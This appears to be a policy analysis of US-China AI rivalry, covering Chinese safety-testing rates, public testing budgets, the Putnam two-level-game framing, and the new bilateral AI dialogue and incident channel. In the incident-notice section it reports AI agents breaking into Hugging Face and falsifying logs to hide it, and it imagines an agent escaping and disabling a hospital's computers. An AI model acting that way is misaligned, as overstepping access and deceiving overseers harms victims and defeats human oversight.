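The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and nine of those 31 had results by the day of release. None of the major developers had published tests of a frontier text model that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

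The two counts are compatible, because a developer that published results for one model out of 50 would count as a success for Concordia and as 49 failures for SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis's count also includes years when hardly anyone published such tests. Companies may also have run tests that they kept private. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, although the leading ones have published safety reports for some of their major models.

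A shortage of money also holds back Chinese safety research, and would do so even without a race with the United States. In ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, a writer who lived in Beijing recalls meeting many talented people who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but could not make a career of it. China has 539 billionaires by Forbes's count, but its charity law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and independent safety groups have almost no funding.

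Chinese companies have taken some safety steps while competing hard. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026, then a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on how Moonshot's Kimi can help with cyberattacks, both in October. In May, Concordia had found through its own monitoring that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Since these developers started with so little safety work, the evidence from China fits slow and uneven growth better than erosion.

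### Public money for testing

The American government has kept CAISI's budget at $10 million a year. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, but CAISI now has far more capable models to test. The British AI Security Institute says it has about £66 million a year.

China's counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began in February 2025 as a network of existing organisations and was not set up to test models itself (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Some of those organisations do safety research with state money, but there is no public total for comparison.

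Britain's budget may be larger because countries outside the contest for first place find it easier to fund caution. But Britain also hosted the first international AI safety summit, in 2023, under a prime minister who took a personal interest in the subject. A comparison of two countries cannot show which mattered more. Government budgets also exclude what developers spend on testing, which is probably much more than any of these governments spends.

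### Domestic or foreign pressure

Politicians cite China when they explain why they oppose a rule, and companies also cite China when they lobby politicians. But when companies explain why they might relax a safety measure, they cite other developers in general or, in leaked accounts, American rivals. The reason companies give therefore seems to depend partly on their audience.

Catherine Thorbecke, the Bloomberg columnist who wrote the Korea Times piece, thinks that for AI companies "the fiercest pressure comes from one another". Karpf likewise describes a race for market share and investors' money. The timing of GPT-4o supports them, because OpenAI rushed the model's tests eight months before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese competition a common worry in the United States. American companies are also much closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals, and in the race models the closest rival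 usually limits the leader's caution.

Others think that fear of China harms safety by blocking regulation. A common rule would let all the American companies slow down together, and Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can do so alone without regulation. But *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development, because any advantage China has, real or imagined, seems to call for a larger lead. On this view, fear of China could weaken a company's safety work even if nobody there thought about China. Anthropic's complaint that politicians now favour competitiveness fits this view.

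If both views are right, it makes little sense to divide the damage between the two kinds of rivalry. Suppose a company would test a model for ten weeks if it had no domestic competitors, but tests for only four because it has them. Only fear of China stops the government from adopting a rule that would raise this to nine weeks. Removing the domestic competitors would add six weeks, and removing the fear of China would add five. Those gains add up to 11 weeks, although the company has cut only six. Either change would restore all or most of the lost time, so each rivalry can look like the main cause.

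The government might not adopt the rule even if it stopped worrying about China, and this is the weak point in the second view. American technology companies have fought regulation for decades, often successfully, and Congress spent years debating a general data privacy law without passing one. Some politicians would oppose a testing rule because they distrust regulation or want AI to help the economy grow.

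No comparison cleanly separates the effects of rivalry between states from those of competition between companies. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, OpenAI added its clause about competitors and Anthropic later dropped its pledge. But Trump also took office that month and revoked Biden's order on AI safety, and competition among American companies was growing. The European Union, which is not trying to beat China to superintelligence, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it also has far fewer frontier companies to lobby against such a law. Chinese developers also face both kinds of rivalry.

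A better test would change either domestic or foreign competition while the other stayed the same. If Washington let American companies agree on a slower pace while Chinese companies carried on, longer testing would suggest that domestic competition was the main problem. So would continued cuts to testing by American companies after the two governments reached an agreement. Researchers could also compare testing times after surprise releases by Chinese and American rivals, but developers rarely publish how many days their testers had.

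## Talks between Washington and Beijing as a test of coordination

If rivalry makes both countries neglect safety, an agreement between them would be the most direct remedy. American and Chinese officials have talked about AI since May 2024. So far they have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and to tell each other about serious AI incidents. Neither promise requires developers to test models for longer or release them later.

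### A deal abroad that people at home will accept

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A negotiator bargains with a foreign government and also with groups at home that can block the result, such as legislators who vote on a treaty, or ministries and companies that would have to carry it out. Putnam calls the deals these domestic groups would accept a win-set, and two countries can agree only on a deal in both win-sets.

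Suppose the United States and China are negotiating over how many times a year foreign inspectors may visit each country's largest data centres. The American president wants many visits but would accept as few as four, while the Chinese leader wants few but would accept as many as 12. If they split the difference, they agree on eight.

Now suppose the US Senate would reject any deal with fewer than eight visits. The possible deals shrink to between eight and 12, and splitting the difference gives ten. The president gets more visits than he would have won without the Senate's limit, because he can truthfully say that it will not accept fewer than eight. But if China's security ministry also refuses more than six, no number is acceptable to everyone, even though both leaders would accept anything from four to 12.

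A divided government gains this advantage only if the other side believes it is divided. Putnam thinks a dictatorship has more trouble convincing the other side, because foreigners doubt that anyone at home can stop the leader. Chinese negotiators may therefore gain little by pointing to quarrels among their ministries, even when the quarrels are real.

Disagreement within a country can also make a deal possible. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam found that some officials in each country already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, and used the foreign pressure to win the argument at home. An official in Washington or Beijing who wants longer testing of frontier models could use an AI agreement in the same way.

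Putnam also distinguishes governments that break a promise on purpose from those that cannot get it carried out at home. AI agreements are especially vulnerable to the second problem because private companies do most AI development and hold most of the information about it.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society, a technology official from the National Security Council and a State Department technology envoy led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The dialogue did not continue after Trump replaced Biden. Asia Society blames this mainly on the lack of people with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. A simpler explanation is that Trump discarded much of Biden's AI policy.

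In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They probably gave up little by doing so, since neither government had announced any plan to let a machine decide whether to launch.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit. The American government issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society.

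The United States and China held the first session of the new dialogue in New York on 20 September 2026, as part of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains only one sentence about the AI discussions. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations.

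Later that week, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House promised another round by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His remarks are the closest the talks have come to safety investment. Gilad Abiri, who criticised the "Regulation Sacrifice", goes further in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), where he says the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they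 release a system.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

Officials had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They also have tariff cuts to settle and a trade truce that expires on 10 January, so AI may get little of their time.

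Bessent and He Lifeng have far more political power than the officials who met in Geneva, but neither runs a body that tests AI models. Asia Society notes that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that Bessent's staff is small. He Lifeng is responsible for finance, commerce and trade with the United States, but he does not supervise China's internet regulator or army.

Including AI in trade talks could help, because one side might accept an AI agreement in return for lower tariffs. But a quarrel about farm exports could then hold up an agreement on AI accidents.

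### What each government reports

The table compares the two governments' public accounts. For May 2026 it relies on Asia Society's description.

| Meeting | Both governments report | Only the American side reports | Only the Chinese side reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, May 2024** | A discussion of AI risks | Concern about China's misuse of AI | Objections to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
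| **Lima, November 2024** | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | – | – |
| **Beijing, May 2026** | – | – | A new AI dialogue |
| **Washington, September 2026** | A channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications | An agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" | – |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | A wish to work together on AI safety | Human involvement in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | Xi's call to keep AI under human control at all times |

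The Lima statement is stronger evidence of an agreement than Bessent's account of Shenzhen, because both governments put it in writing. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included the military promise. Xinhua's account, which Global Times (2026) carried, reports that Xi called for human control of AI in general but does not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to less than Bessent described, or his government may not want to advertise a limit on its own army.

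Bessent also described the promise in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second might require only that a person order the attack, as commanders already do. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

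Meanwhile, the American and Chinese militaries both want more automation. On 30 September the Pentagon's chief, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target would be "involved" in the decision, but might simply accept what the machine recommends.

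The two militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The Chinese defence ministry's account, in Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), covers safety at sea and in the air but does not mention AI.

### The gap between expertise and authority

In its July 2026 analysis, Asia Society argues that mistrust is only part of the problem. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the ability to test frontier models and the authority to order action on the results often belong to different people.

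In the United States, CAISI has the most experience testing models but cannot hold back a release. The security agencies have more power, but they know more about networks and foreign threats than about how models behave. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency comes closer to having both expertise and power, but only on nuclear and radiological weapons. Since April 2024 it has run classified tests of whether Anthropic's models could help someone build one.

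China's internet regulator, the CAC, can block a chatbot's public release, but the people learning to test AI models for dangerous abilities work at institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

It is hard to decide which American and Chinese institutions should talk to each other, because CAISI is a government agency and its closest Chinese counterpart is a network of institutes. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the American Entity List since 2025, which would make its participation awkward. CAISI's participation is awkward too, because the companies it assesses include Chinese ones. Chinese researchers say they need access to a system to judge its safety, but people in Washington can take this as a request for American technology.

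The Asia Society suggests that the talks begin with the risk that AI could help people make nuclear or biological weapons. China's AI safety framework lists this kind of misuse, and neither government wants such knowledge to spread. Hacking is harder to discuss because American officials accuse China of attacking US infrastructure and copying US models, yet the incident channel will probably deal mostly with hacking.

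The American side has changed since July. Senior CAISI officials are due to move into the White House, which could narrow the gap. But Trump has also replaced his cyber director, so the Chinese side may have to get to know someone new.

### One incident notice, step by step

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing gets onto the internet and shuts down a hospital's computers in Shanghai. For China's government to hear about it through the new channel, four things would have to happen:

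1. The company reports the incident. It first has to notice, which may be difficult. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face this year, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, as VOA reports. No federal law written for AI developers requires a report. California's law does, but the report goes to the state.
2. An agency judges what happened. CAISI knows the models best, while the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency know more about break-ins. The government has not publicly given any of them the job. If the agent were Chinese, the CAC and the ministries of public security and state security could all claim the case.
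3. The incident meets a threshold. The two governments have not published one. Paul Triolo, the technology consultant, thinks unauthorised access to computers in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm. The hospital would qualify either way, but an agent that copied files without damaging anything might qualify only under Triolo's version.
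4. Washington tells Beijing. Public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Somebody in Beijing also has to answer. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

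People at each step also have reasons to wait. The company may fear lawsuits, and a security agency may not want to reveal a weakness that the agent exploited. While they hesitate, investigators in Shanghai might trace the attack to an American computer and conclude that it was deliberate. A quick warning with few details would therefore be more useful than a complete report two weeks later.

Triolo says both countries first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. Without them, an American president could sincerely promise to warn China of such incidents and then fail to do so because nobody had told him about one. This would be an example of Putnam's second kind of broken promise.

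### The chip rule before Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued new restrictions on chips. The restrictions are meant to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

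Commerce officials had a domestic reason to look tough, because Bessent had publicly criticised the department over Megaspeed on 13 November. They are unlikely to have written the whole rule in three days, but the dispute may have affected when they published it. The rule could also have protected Trump from the charge that he was soft on China. An analyst who treats the United States as a single actor might miss these motives and see the timing only as a deliberate show of strength. Chinese officials had no sure way to tell which of these reasons mattered.

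The meeting went ahead despite the rule, and Xi called for closer communication on AI safety. The two leaders can evidently discuss shared dangers while they disagree over chips, though the disagreement may reduce what China is willing to offer.

### Why the talks have produced so little

Mistrust, the difficulty of verification, conflicting interests and divided governments could each explain the thin results. Their importance depends on which agreement is missing.

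Conflicting interests are probably the main reason the two countries have not discussed limiting the speed of AI development. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while staying ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China, for its part, is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

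A slowdown would also require inspections inside laboratories. The military promise would be even harder to verify, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show whether a person or a program chose the target. Better organisation inside the two governments would not remove these obstacles.

The incident channel should be much easier. Both countries benefit from knowing that an attack was an accident, and a warning requires no inspections. Mistrust could still make officials withhold details or doubt a warning, but it doesn't prevent each government from choosing an agency to handle the calls. If the channel still has no staff or no threshold for using it, divided responsibility within the governments is a good explanation.

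But Trump and Xi could each give an agency the job in a day. American agencies dropped Anthropic's products over a weekend when Trump told them to. The two leaders may not consider the channel urgent, or their officials may have settled more than they have announced. Asia Society treats mistrust and competition as fundamental and expects the wider process to take at least one to two years. Triolo is an honorary fellow there, so his similar view is not independent support.

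It is also too early to call the channel a failure. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement in June 1963, and the line was working about ten weeks later. By the end of November 2026, only nine weeks had passed since the Washington summit. An AI channel is more complicated than a teleprinter link because officials have to work out what happened before they can send a warning.

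The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described may make it clearer what is holding the talks back. If the main problem is that nobody has both the knowledge and the authority, the talks should progress once each government sends both its testers and someone who can make decisions. If the problem is rivalry, the two sides may compare methods willingly until one of them proposes a test that would delay a release.
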